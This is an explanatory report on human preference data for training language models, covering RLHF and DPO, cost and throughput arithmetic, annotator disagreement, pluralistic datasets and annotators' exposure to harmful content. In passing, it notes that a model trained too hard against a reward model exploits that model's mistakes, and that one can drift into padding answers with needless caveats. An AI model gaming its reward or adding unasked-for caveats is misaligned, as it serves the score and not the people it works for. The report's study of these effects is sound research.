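# The cost and scalability of human preference data: price, throughput and the exposure of annotators to harmful content

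## What is human preference data, and who produces it?

Human preference data is a record of which answers people prefer. A developer shows a person, called an annotator, a request and two or more answers from an AI model. The annotator picks the best answer, and that choice is recorded as a preference label. Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, buy these labels in bulk and use them to train their models to give the kind of answer people pick. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It depends on paid human work, which takes time and sometimes exposes annotators to unpleasant material.

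### Why comparisons

Training a model by trial and error requires a score that a computer can calculate. In chess, the score can be the result of the game, but for many other tasks nobody knows how to write the formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. A programmer would need to define success in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a robot trained on a rough definition often satisfies it without doing what anyone wanted. Demonstrating the task may not work either, if the robot's body is very different from a human's. But a person can watch two attempts and say which looks better. The study's annotators compared video clips one or two seconds long, and about an hour of their judgements was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

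Lambert argues in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. In *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject, he asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One produced neat rhyming couplets, the other a looser poem that plays on the fish's three-second memory. There is no answer key for this task, but most readers will have a favourite. A preference label records only that someone preferred one answer to the others shown, and all of them may have been wrong.

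### From one choice to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic version of the process, which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The request for the goldfish poem can stand in for one of the paper's prompts (user requests).

The model writes several answers to the prompt, which differ because it chooses its words partly at random. An annotator then reads them and picks the best or ranks them. With two answers, the result is a preference pair, which consists of the prompt, one answer marked "chosen" and one marked "rejected". To speed up collection, Ouyang and colleagues showed annotators between four and nine answers at once. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains thirty-six, but the pairs overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled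 all the pairs together as if they were separate pieces of evidence, the model they were training began to memorise the data after a single pass. The number of pairs in a dataset can therefore overstate how much human judgement went into it.

The pairs go into a reward model, a second model whose only job is to predict how highly people would rate an answer. It gives each answer a number, r. The link between those numbers and people's choices is a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model:

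$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \text{sigmoid}(r(A) - r(B)) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives the rhyming poem a score of 1.5 and the looser one 0.5. The difference is 1, and the sigmoid of 1 is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that an annotator would choose the rhyming poem. If the annotator does choose it, training moves the two scores slightly further apart. If the annotator chooses the other poem, training pushes the scores in the opposite direction, and nearly three times as strongly, because the model had given that choice a lower probability. Only the difference between the scores affects the prediction, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give 73%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds of one beating the other.

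The formula assumes that a single number can represent how good an answer is, but Lambert notes that people's preferences change as they work, depend on how the question is asked, and can be circular when the material is complicated (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A). People also make mistakes, which Christiano and colleagues allowed for by treating 10% of choices as coin flips. As a result, the predicted probability of a choice never exceeds 95%, however large the gap in scores.

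In the last stage, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores. A penalty limits how far the language model moves from its starting point, since too much training towards higher scores leads it to exploit the reward model's mistakes. RLHF saves human effort at this stage because the reward model, already trained on people's judgements, replaces annotators. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts here without any human labels, and the annotators in the 2017 robot and video-game experiments judged less than 1% of what the system did.

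The saving shrinks as the model changes. Lambert reports that labels work best when the answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one, so developers collect labels in rounds, and a batch that arrives late may be of little use.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that uses the same pairs without a separate reward model. It replaces r in the Bradley–Terry formula with the language model's own probability for an answer, relative to that of a frozen reference copy. Training then raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. This saves a good deal of computing but does not reduce the human labelling required.

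### What else goes by the name of human data

Besides preference labels, developers buy other kinds of human work at different prices, such as demonstrations, in which a person writes the whole answer for the model to imitate. Ouyang and colleagues' training data had demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and rankings for about 33,000. Rafailov and colleagues point out that comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. But demonstrations don't have to come from the current model, so developers can collect them under less time pressure.

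In rubric grading, the annotator checks one answer against a list of criteria. The InstructGPT annotators rated each answer from 1 to 7 and then answered eleven yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it made things up or gave harmful advice. OpenAI had first asked whether the answer was "potentially harmful", but dropped this broader question because annotators had to guess too much about how someone might use the text. A person can also write the rubric once and have a language model apply it, which produces AI labels instead of human ones.

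A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, so no person has to judge each answer. Code can check that a description of the ocean uses only lowercase letters, compare a maths answer with a known solution, or run unit tests on a program. Someone still has to write the problem and the test, and many requests have no such test. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a public dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, gives the example of an engaging story, where creativity, pace and plot all matter but a program can't confirm any of them.

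These categories overlap. A program can build preference pairs that contain no human preference, using a correct solution as the chosen answer and an incorrect one as the rejected answer. A single preference label may also include ratings and written explanations. NVIDIA told annotators in its full guidelines to rate both answers on five scales, justify each helpfulness score in 50 to 250 words, and explain the final choice in another 10 to 50, for a total of 110 to 550 words per comparison.

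It is hard to estimate what preference labels cost from the size of "the data-labelling market" or one vendor's revenue, because both can include other work. OpenAI's contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked answers under the same arrangement, and the industry now also sells training environments, which are simulated tasks in which a model can practise.

### Laboratory, vendor, annotator

A vendor often recruits, trains and pays the annotators and checks their work, so they have no direct contract with the laboratory whose model they judge. OpenAI dealt more directly with its annotators for InstructGPT. After using a screening test to select about 40 people, hired through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company, it answered their questions in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues say the model learned the preferences of these annotators and of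 the researchers who instructed them, not "human values" in any wider sense.

The NVIDIA dataset had a much larger workforce of more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. Scale AI supplied annotators for general, scientific and programming questions, and a second vendor, Translated, supplied them for thirteen languages other than English. The scientific questions went to people with a relevant degree and the programming questions to people with experience as software engineers. Americans made up 57% of the general pool but only 25% of the programming pool, where India accounted for 20% and Egypt for 15%.

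The vendor may influence the preference data. Scale AI's annotators tended to prefer one answer strongly, while Translated's tended to rate the two answers as nearly equal. Wang and colleagues suspect that the companies train annotators differently, but they also think the multilingual prompts may have been easier, which would make the answers closer in quality. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

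Lambert, who commissioned human data while at the AI company Hugging Face, describes how a purchase works. The laboratory and vendor first agree on long written instructions. The labels then arrive in weekly batches, over about six weeks for a contract of around $500,000, and the laboratory discards much of the early material. Buyers have to book annotators for mathematics or code weeks ahead. He says some vendors delivered what they had promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. This is one buyer's account, and vendors would presumably describe the process differently.

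Roughly 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026 and generated around 133 million exchanges with its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a press account of a risk report by the company. Outside vendors vetted these people. Most of them could hold open conversations as well as rate fixed answers, so the number of exchanges doesn't show how many labels Anthropic bought.

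Little else about this workforce is public. Anthropic told Stanford CRFM, for its *Anthropic Transparency Report*, that it uses internal teams and a variety of outside vendors, but it did not name the vendors or disclose what the workers earn or where they live. Other companies disclose little more. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave thirteen developers an average of 41 points out of 100 for openness, down from 58 the year before, with training data among the most opaque subjects. Part of that drop may come from changes in the companies and questions that the index covers.

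### Four jobs that people confuse

News stories about "data labellers" can mean any of these:

| Work | What the worker does | What the result is for |
|---|---|---|
| Preference labelling | Picks the better of two or more answers to a prompt | Training a model towards answers people prefer |
| Toxicity labelling | Marks whether a text contains, for example, sexual or violent content | Training a filter, or measuring how often a model produces such text |
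| Red teaming | Tries to make a model produce harmful output | Recording faults so that developers can correct them |
| Content moderation | Decides whether a user's post, image or video breaks a platform's rules | Keeping the post or taking it down |

Content moderation need not involve a language model, but this report covers it because much of the clinical evidence on harm comes from moderators. It is an open question whether that evidence also applies to annotators.

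The same people often do the other three jobs. Anthropic says that its crowd workers do "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", and ConductAtlas, a website that tracks company policies, found the same sentence in the documentation for the more recent Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI's annotators ranked answers to everyday requests and also rated model output on a public collection of prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. The researchers deliberately included many of the worst prompts in that second task. Sexual or violent answers to ordinary customers' requests, by contrast, were too rare to compare models meaningfully.

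The developer's choice of prompts therefore affects what an annotator has to read more than the job title does. NVIDIA removed profanity and harmful or illegal content before its annotators started, but it did this partly by hand, so some people still had to view the material.

Three things limit how much preference data a developer can collect: money, annotators' time and attention, and the harm that labelling can do to them. Even a small contract costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed three to five seconds to compare two video clips. For the NVIDIA dataset, an annotator had to read roughly a thousand words per comparison, made up on average of about 2,600 characters of conversation and two answers of about 1,700 characters each, and at least three people had to read every pair. Annotators are also exposed to harmful content, because someone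 has to read violent or abusive answers before a model can learn from human judgement which ones to avoid.

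## What does one preference label cost, and how many can a team produce?

The price of a preference pair depends mostly on what annotators earn, how long a judgement takes and how many people judge the same pair. The buyer also pays for things other than labelling, and some of the finished pairs turn out to be unusable. One formula covers all of this:

$$\text{cost per usable pair} = \frac{\text{hourly pay} \times \text{hours per judgement} \times \text{judgements per pair} \times \text{overhead factor}}{\text{share of pairs kept}}$$

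The overhead factor is the buyer's total spending divided by the wages for time spent labelling. At a factor of 1.5, the buyer spends another 50 cents per dollar of those wages on overhead such as the vendor's margin, platform fees, training and quality review. Buyers pay for several judgements per pair because annotators often disagree.

If annotators earn $20 an hour and take three minutes per judgement, each judgement costs $1 in wages. Three judgements per pair cost $3, and overhead raises this to $4.50. If the buyer keeps 90% of the pairs, each usable pair costs $5.00, or $1.67 per label. The inputs are assumptions chosen for illustration.

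At that price, 100,000 usable pairs cost $500,000. They also take about 16,700 hours of labelling. How many weeks that means depends on the team's throughput:

$$\text{usable pairs per week} = \frac{\text{annotators} \times \text{productive hours per week} \times \text{share of pairs kept}}{\text{hours per judgement} \times \text{judgements per pair}}$$

Fifty annotators who each spend 30 hours a week judging answers produce 9,000 usable pairs a week, so they need about 11 weeks to produce 100,000. If the vendor pays them for 40 hours a week, the other ten belong in the overhead factor and would alone bring it to 1.33. The contract of around $500,000 that Lambert described ran for about six weeks. Delivering 100,000 pairs in that time at the example's pace would take about 93 annotators.

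### Which term matters most

| Term and starting value | Halved | Doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, $20 | $2.50 a pair, 11 weeks | $10.00 a pair, 11 weeks |
| Time per judgement, 3 minutes | $2.50, 5.6 weeks | $10.00, 22 weeks |
| Judgements per pair, 3 | $2.50, 5.6 weeks | $10.00, 22 weeks |
| Overhead factor, 1.5 | Cannot fall below 1, which gives $3.33 and 11 weeks | $10.00, 11 weeks |
| Share of pairs kept, 90% | $10.00, 22 weeks | Cannot exceed 100%, which gives $4.50 and 10 weeks |

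Because the terms multiply, doubling pay has the same effect on the price as doubling the time per judgement. But only time, judgements per pair and the share kept change the schedule. A low share kept can also raise the price much more than a high one can lower it. A vendor whose work was all usable would save the buyer 50 cents a pair, while one whose work was half unusable would add $4, bringing the price to $9.00.

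The time per judgement probably matters most because it varies so much. Published timings for comparing two answers range from ten seconds to seven minutes, a factor of about 40. Pay also varies widely when the work needs an expert, but a higher wage doesn't give each annotator more hours to work.

Spending less time on each label can make the labels less useful, which the formula doesn't show. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the company Skywork AI, compared several ways of having people check preference pairs. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their work raised the reward model's average benchmark score from 71.0 to 71.4. When they also had guidance for each pair and could use search engines and other tools, the score reached 74.2. The comparison wasn't designed to measure time, but annotators take longer when they look facts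 up than when they guess.

### How long a judgement takes

In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), a study of whether language models can imitate individual annotators, 21 people judged 100 items from each of two datasets, taking 56 to 57 seconds per judgement on average. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) measured 419 seconds, or about seven minutes, for annotators to compare two long answers to a deliberately difficult question about a source document. The study had only four annotators, but its task is closer to what people now ask of chatbots than comparing two short replies is.

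With the other values in the example unchanged, a pair costs $1.58 if a judgement takes 57 seconds, and fifty annotators finish 100,000 pairs in about three and a half weeks. If a judgement takes 419 seconds, a pair costs $11.64 and the same work takes 26 weeks. Actual payroll costs would be somewhat higher in both cases, because the *PERSONAJUDGE* researchers removed idle pauses longer than 30 seconds and CH-Wang and colleagues left out unusually long sessions.

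The three minutes in the example would be too short for the NVIDIA dataset, where a comparison is roughly a thousand words long. Reading that at 250 words a minute takes four minutes, and the annotators then had to write their justifications.

How much time an explanation adds seems to depend on when the annotator gives it. The *PERSONAJUDGE* evaluators talked through their reasoning afterwards, which took another 4.6 to 5.1 minutes per item, about five times as long as the judgement. CH-Wang and colleagues asked annotators to highlight the passages they liked or disliked and tick reasons for each. Annotation took 455 seconds with this step and 419 without it, a 9% increase. Their annotators already had to read both answers closely to choose between them, so marking passages along the way added little time.

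The highlights also make a price per pair hard to interpret. A language model rewrote each passage that the annotators disliked, and each rewrite formed a new preference pair with the version before it. One annotated comparison could yield 10.4 pairs on average, which cuts the human time per pair to less than a ninth. But CH-Wang and colleagues warn against simply counting pairs. Training on 1,303 step-by-step rewrites gave a slightly better model than training on 277 complete rewrites, but the difference was not statistically significant.

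Rankings have a similar effect. With answers as long as NVIDIA's, an annotator reads about 6,000 characters to compare two of them. Ranking nine answers to the same prompt means reading about 17,900 characters but yields 36 pairs, or roughly 500 characters per pair. This nominally cuts the reading per pair by a factor of twelve, but the real saving is much smaller because the pairs overlap.

### What published prices leave out

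Lambert estimates that a piece of human preference data in 2026 costs about $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt. In 2023, Lee, Phatale and colleagues estimated $0.67 in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, using a price list that charged by length and excluding the cost of training annotators. The $5 example is within Lambert's range, but his figures are one practitioner's rough estimates and don't come from a survey of contracts.

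The Skywork project reports much lower costs. Liu and colleagues estimate that each annotated pair took 10 seconds to 5 minutes and cost $0.10 to $0.70, and they use $0.50 in a sample budget. Fewer and shorter judgements could explain the tenfold gap between $0.50 and $5, without very low pay. If each pair gets one judgement instead of three, and pay, overhead and the share kept are the same as in the $5 example, $0.50 pays for a 54-second judgement, which is almost exactly the average length in *PERSONAJUDGE*.

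The Skywork annotators also had an easier job than many. The pairs came from public datasets, so nobody had to write prompts or generate answers. Language models had already checked many of the factual answers, and annotators could discard pairs that were too ambiguous to judge. Some of the paper's authors also annotated pairs without pay. If the most expensive pairs were also the slowest, $0.70 for five minutes comes to $8.40 an hour, so paid annotators must have earned far less than $20 an hour.

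Liu and colleagues say that fewer than 20 annotators produced about 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week over roughly nine months, or about 78,000 to 117,000 in total. They also say that "fewer than 500K pairs" passed through full human verification. The two statements are consistent, but producing close to 500,000 would have taken about 12,800 annotations a week. The larger figure may include the 80,000 pairs in the project's starting dataset, but adding those still leaves the total below 200,000. So 500,000 is best read as a loose upper limit, and the team probably produced around 100,000 annotations.

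The team also worked more slowly than the time per annotation would allow. At the full five minutes each, 3,000 annotations a week would take 250 hours, or about eight people working 30 productive hours each. At one minute each, two people could have done it. The annotators may have worked part-time, or spent much of their time on other parts of the project. In either case, multiplying the number of annotators by the speed of a single judgement would have overestimated the team's output.

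The figure of $1.30 per pair comes from a different kind of work, described by Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, in which 324 American crowdworkers tried to make Anthropic's models behave badly. Most of them earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations. Their pay came to at least $60,000 for 38,961 conversations, or about $1.54 each. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, used this project to estimate a price for human preference data. They divided the $60,000 by either the 38,961 conversations or the roughly 45,000 samples in the public release, which gave a range of $1.30 to $1.55, and adopted the lower end. They describe it as an estimate of the cost of commissioning similar data again, counting only the annotators' labour.

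A red-teaming conversation can contain several preference pairs, because the worker chose the more harmful of two answers after each turn. Most conversations had between one and four turns, and a four-turn conversation works out to about 39 cents per pair. Part of that money paid for writing the messages, which an ordinary preference annotator may not have to do.

Banerjee and colleagues apply the same $1.30 to NVIDIA's dataset, where at least three people read each pair. Split among three people, $1.30 pays each for 78 seconds at $20 an hour, or about two and a half minutes at $10, which is too little time to read a thousand words carefully and explain the choice. They checked that their main results hold at prices from $1.00 to $1.60, but the real cost of data like NVIDIA's is probably several times higher.

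Estimates of overhead differ even more, depending on whose costs they include. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, spent £234 on wages and £77.92 on fees to Prolific, a platform for recruiting study participants, for an overhead factor of 1.33. The total of $416 bought labels for 5,000 comments at 8.3 cents per comment, but annotators were judging single short comments, with about 19 seconds of paid work on each, rather than comparing AI answers.

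At the other extreme, Ganguli and colleagues say that including engineers' time and the cost of training and running the models would raise their $60,000 at least tenfold. Each red-teaming conversation would then cost more than $15. A laboratory would have some of those engineers and computers anyway, so counting their full cost may overstate the cost of the data. Still, the 1.5 in the example allows for a vendor's costs but hardly any of the laboratory's own staff costs.

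### How large the programmes have been

About 40 contractors produced roughly 33,000 rankings for InstructGPT. These rankings contain between 198,000 and 1.2 million pairs, depending on how many answers each one covered.

Meta collected more than one million comparisons for Llama 2, a family of language models it released in 2023. *Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, repeats an estimate that this data cost around $8 million, or less than $8 per comparison. The estimate comes from Lambert's newsletter, *Interconnects*, and not from Meta's accounts. The price range in Lambert's book comes from the same writer, so the two figures are not independent. At the example's price of $5 per comparison, a million comparisons would cost $5 million and take 50 annotators more than two years. A vendor would need 500 annotators to finish in 11 weeks.

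Figures from 2025 and 2026 are harder to convert into labels. Anthropic's 133 million exchanges average about 2,700 over a year for each person with access, but there is no count of the labels among them. The Skywork dataset contains 40 million pairs, forty times the roughly one million for Llama 2, but people fully verified at most slightly more than 1% of them. Language models and reward models did the rest. The size of a recent dataset is therefore a poor guide to how much human labour went into it.

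### What money cannot speed up at once

A buyer can finish sooner by hiring more annotators, but they have to be found and trained first. If each new annotator needs two weeks of paid training at the example's 30 hours a week and $20 an hour, training costs $1,200 a person. With 50 annotators, the whole project lasts 13 weeks, and training uses $60,000 of the roughly $167,000 that the example sets aside for overhead. With 100 annotators, it lasts just under eight weeks, but training uses $120,000 for the same number of labels. Specialists take longer to find, which is presumably why buyers have to book annotators for mathematics and code weeks ahead.

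The number of people hired can also be a misleading measure of capacity. In Ganguli and colleagues' project, about 50 of the roughly 300 workers produced about 80% of the conversations. Losing a dozen of those 50 would have reduced output far more than losing a hundred of the others, and hiring twice as many people would not necessarily have doubled it.

Close reading is tiring, and annotators can't do it for every hour they are at work. If they manage 20 productive hours a week instead of 30, the example takes nearly 17 weeks instead of 11. A buyer who pays by the label pays the same either way, while one who pays by the hour also pays for the slower hours. But paying by the label rewards speed. Some of the crowdworkers who earned a fixed sum per set of conversations reused a template, asking the model for an insulting term for one thing after another and changing only a word or two. For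 a separate task, in which people reviewed finished conversations, Ganguli and colleagues paid by the hour because professionals had warned them that quotas add to the stress of reading harmful material.

Careless work like this makes quality review necessary, which takes people away from labelling. If the example's 50 annotators also recheck one judgement in five, and a recheck takes as long as the original, the total rises to 20,000 hours and the project takes more than 13 weeks. Review takes longest at the start, when instructions are still unclear and, in Lambert's experience, the laboratory discards much of the data it receives.

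Labels also become less useful as the model changes, because a reward model learns from the faults in the answers that annotators compared. Suppose an early version of a chatbot often invents sources, and annotators consistently reject those answers. After training, the chatbot invents fewer sources but has begun to pad its answers with needless caveats. The old pairs contain few examples of padding, so the reward model has little basis for penalising it, and further training may encourage it. Lambert describes a similar mismatch when a small model learns to copy a larger model's text, then makes mistakes of its own that it never learned to recover from.

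This is why laboratories collect labels in rounds instead of ordering a year's supply at once. If the model changes every two weeks, the example's 50 annotators can deliver 18,000 usable pairs for each version. To get all 100,000 for a single version, the laboratory would need about 280 annotators, and would have no work for most of them while the model is in training. If a fifth of the usable pairs become outdated before anyone trains on them, the share kept falls from 90% to 72% and the price per usable pair rises from $5.00 to $6.25.

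It is less clear how quickly labels lose their value. Liu and colleagues built their reward models entirely from existing public pairs, nearly all of which contained text from various other language models. They used one of these reward models to train two models of seven and eight billion parameters (small by current standards), and both scored higher than versions trained with the company's earlier reward models. Old pairs can evidently still be useful, at least after careful checking and for small models. But the experiment did not compare them with fresh labels on answers from the models being trained, so it doesn't show how much better a new batch would have been.

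## How many labels are needed when annotators disagree?

The $5 example assumed three judgements per pair. Whether three is the right number depends on why annotators disagree. If one of them has made a mistake, such as overlooking a false claim in a confident answer, more judgements help because the other annotators will usually outvote the mistaken one. But annotators can also disagree when nobody has made a mistake. If one person wants a message of condolence to mention God and another doesn't, more labels can show how many people hold each preference, but not who is right.

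Disagreement caused by careless clicking looks the same in the labels as disagreement caused by differing tastes. A developer can get some idea of the cause by showing annotators the same pair again a few weeks later. Someone who clicked carelessly may well choose differently the second time, while someone with a settled taste probably won't. The test is imperfect because tastes also change.

### How much a majority vote helps

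Suppose that every pair has one better answer, and that two annotators each pick it with probability q, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{agreement rate} = q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report an agreement rate of about 63% for the data behind an early Anthropic chatbot. Two people flipping coins would agree 50% of the time. Solving the equation for 63% gives q = 0.755, so each annotator would be right about three times in four. (The equation has another solution, 0.245, in which both annotators are usually wrong. Agreement alone can't rule that out.)

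A majority of three is right when all three annotators are right or exactly two of them are, which has a probability of q³ + 3q²(1−q), or about 0.85. At the example's rates, larger panels would do this:

| Judgements per pair | Majority is right | Price per usable pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.5% | $1.67 |
| 3 | 85% | $5.00 |
| 5 | 90% | $8.33 |
| 7 | 93% | $11.67 |

Each additional $3.33 spent on labeling the same pair adds less than the one before. The $5 that pays for three labels on one pair could instead pay for one label on each of three pairs. Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" meant and did not filter workers by agreement, hoping that a large and varied dataset would be worth as much as a smaller one with more checks. This can work because a reward model learns from thousands of pairs, so random mistakes on similar pairs partly cancel out.

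However, the 63% figure doesn't fit the equation well. Banerjee and colleagues cite it as agreement between annotators, but it is the rate at which Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers on about 320 examples. The equation assumes that annotators are equally accurate, and there is little reason to think the two groups were. If the researchers were right 90% of the time, the crowdworkers would have been right only 66% of the time, and a majority vote of three crowdworkers would have been right 74% of the time. The two groups may also have had different ideas of a helpful answer.

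Other projects report higher agreement. The last two columns apply the same equation to each figure:

| Who judged what | Agreement | Implied accuracy | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and crowdworkers, chatbot answers (Bai and colleagues) | 63% | 75.5% | 85% |
| Annotators who produced OpenAI's training data (Ouyang and colleagues) | 72.6% | 84% | 93% |
| A separate group who produced none of it (Ouyang and colleagues) | 77.3% | 87% | 95% |
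| Two researchers, helpfulness (Banerjee and colleagues) | 80% | 89% | 96% |
| Two researchers, summaries (Banerjee and colleagues) | 60% | 72% | 81% |

The two researchers in the last rows helped write the paper, and they judged only 50 comparisons per task. With so few, the 80% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points and the 60% about 14, so their agreement on summaries may have been no better than chance. Banerjee and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.58 for helpfulness and 0.21 for summaries. Agreement on summaries can be higher. Ouyang and colleagues cite an earlier summarisation project in which researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

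### When more votes don't help

The calculation treats every pair as equally difficult. Suppose instead that 26% of pairs have an obvious winner and that annotators can only guess on the other 74%. They agree on all of the easy pairs and half of the hard ones, which again comes to 63%. A majority vote of three or thirty annotators is then right 63% of the time, the same as a single annotator, because more guesses add no information. Real datasets probably fall somewhere between these two extremes, and the agreement rate doesn't show where.

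Annotators can also share a mistake. Bai and colleagues found that their crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. If none of the three annotators clicks the link, they will all choose the worse answer, and the agreement rate will be high. When a few people do most of the work, their individual habits can also skew the data. About 20 crowdworkers produced roughly 80% of Anthropic's early data, so if one of them liked long answers, that preference could have affected thousands of pairs, and more labels from the same person would only have reinforced it.

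Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA handled disagreement by collecting extra ratings and discarding outliers. Three to five people rated each pair of answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. The researchers kept the three ratings closest to one another, averaged them and rounded the result. If four annotators gave −2, 1, 2 and 2, for example, the −2 would be dropped and the result would be 2. They excluded the whole pair if the three ratings they kept differed by more than two points, or if any annotator had said that neither answer was valid.

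After this filtering, the dataset had a weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, of 0.89. Agreement among the original ratings must have been lower. Reward models trained on the filtered data scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, two tests of how well a model picks the better answer. These scores were about ten points above the best earlier results. But Wang and colleagues say that a large disagreement may mean either that the task was too subjective or that annotators missed something important. The filter removes both kinds, so a developer who wants to know where people's values differ would have to look in the discarded data.

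### What it costs to measure a real difference

When people want different things, the developer needs to know what share of a group prefers each answer. The usual formula for a survey gives the number of people to ask:

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times p(1-p)}{e^2}$$

Here p is the share who prefer one answer, e is the margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. The developer doesn't know p in advance, so it is safest to assume 0.5, which requires the largest sample. For a margin of 5 percentage points, n is about 385. Estimating p separately for ten groups with that margin takes about 3,850 ratings, all on the same question.

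At the example's $1.67 per label, surveying one group on a pair costs about $640, and surveying ten groups costs about $6,400. A majority vote on the same pair costs $5. Surveying ten groups on 1,000 pairs at this precision would cost $6.4 million, more than the example's price for a million ordinary comparisons.

The number of ratings needed rises quickly with greater precision or finer groups. Halving the margin of error to 2.5 points takes four times as many ratings. Dividing people by two genders, five age bands and four religions produces 40 groups, which at 385 people each need 15,400 ratings per question. Even groups of that size are too small to detect a small gap between two of them, because the margin of error on the difference is about 7 points.

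Developers can collect fewer ratings if they don't need a separate estimate for every question. A reward model can learn from many questions that a group tends to like short answers, then apply this to a question that nobody in the group has rated. But checking the prediction still takes a reasonable number of people from that group.

The formula also assumes a random sample, which paid annotators rarely are. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many preference judgements come from a very small pool of people, sometimes within the developer's own organisation, and that crowdwork platforms don't reach much of the world. Hiring ten times as many people from the same platform shrinks the margin of error but still leaves out everyone who doesn't use that platform.

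### Datasets that set out to capture disagreement

Two large public datasets have tried to record different preferences instead of filtering them out. They appear here beside NVIDIA's:

| | PRISM | Community Alignment | HelpSteer3-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 1,500 | 3,603 | More than 6,400 |
| Where they come from | 75 countries of birth | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India | 77 countries and regions |
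| Size | 8,011 conversations | 233,319 comparisons | 40,476 pairs |
| People per prompt | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts | 3 to 5 |
| Treatment of disagreement | Links each rating to a profile of the person | Records who gave each label | Removes outliers and disputed pairs |

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) recruited English speakers through Prolific. Participants completed a survey about their background and values, then each held about six conversations with AI models, some on any topic and others about their values or a controversial subject. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Participants took 70 minutes on average and were paid £9 an hour, for a total of about £15,750, or just under £2 per conversation. The cost was low partly because the researchers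 told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer.

The choice of annotators changed which model ranked first. Llama-7b ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than overall, while mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of this variation is chance, since even random samples of 100 people gave noisy rankings of the top ten models. People also talked about different topics, and some models handled controversial topics better than everyday requests.

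Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a small group choose one model for everyone. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that the wider population rated poorly. Groups of 100 American men tended to choose worse models for the population than mixed groups of 100. In the American sample, people picked the most popular model only 45% of the time when it was among the models they saw. But participants wrote their own prompts, so most prompts had only one rater, and researchers can't use PRISM to cleanly separate a difference in values from a difference in topic or a careless rating.

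In Meta's Community Alignment dataset, some prompts were each given to many annotators. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*) hired the annotators through a labelling platform for $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and annotators explained their choice in 44% of all comparisons. If each comparison took three minutes, wages alone would have been between about $330,000 and $1.05 million. They may have been higher, since annotators chose among four answers, which could take longer. Ten ratings on a prompt can show that annotators disagree, but the margin of error is about 31 percentage points, too wide to measure how they split.

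The same paper also reports a survey of 15,000 other people, whom *Reflections and New Directions* mistakes for the dataset's annotators. The polling company YouGov recruited representative samples in the same five countries, and each person answered 20 of 60 questions. That gives about 5,000 choices per question, or 1,000 per country if the samples were equal, with a margin of error of about 3 points for each country. People chose among AI-generated answers that the researchers had selected to reflect different values, such as religious tradition or individual freedom. Opinions varied widely within every country, but 21 language models answering in English nearly always leaned towards secular values and self-expression. Their answers matched only 41% of people's preferences.

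Collecting more labels cannot help when none of the available answers reflects what an annotator wants. If a grieving user's message produces four secular answers, a religious annotator has to choose one of them, and the label won't show what that annotator wanted. On average, only 15% of ordinary four-answer sets included an answer that reflected traditional values. The figure rose to 60% when researchers asked a model to write four answers with "diverse values" in a single response. Training on ordinary answers hardly shifted models towards a chosen set of values, even when the answers came from 21 different models. When the training used the more varied answers from just one model, the trained models beat the originals in about 70–90% of comparisons. A language model chose the preferred answers and judged the results in these experiments, so they show what models can learn from varied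 options but not how human annotators would have labelled them.

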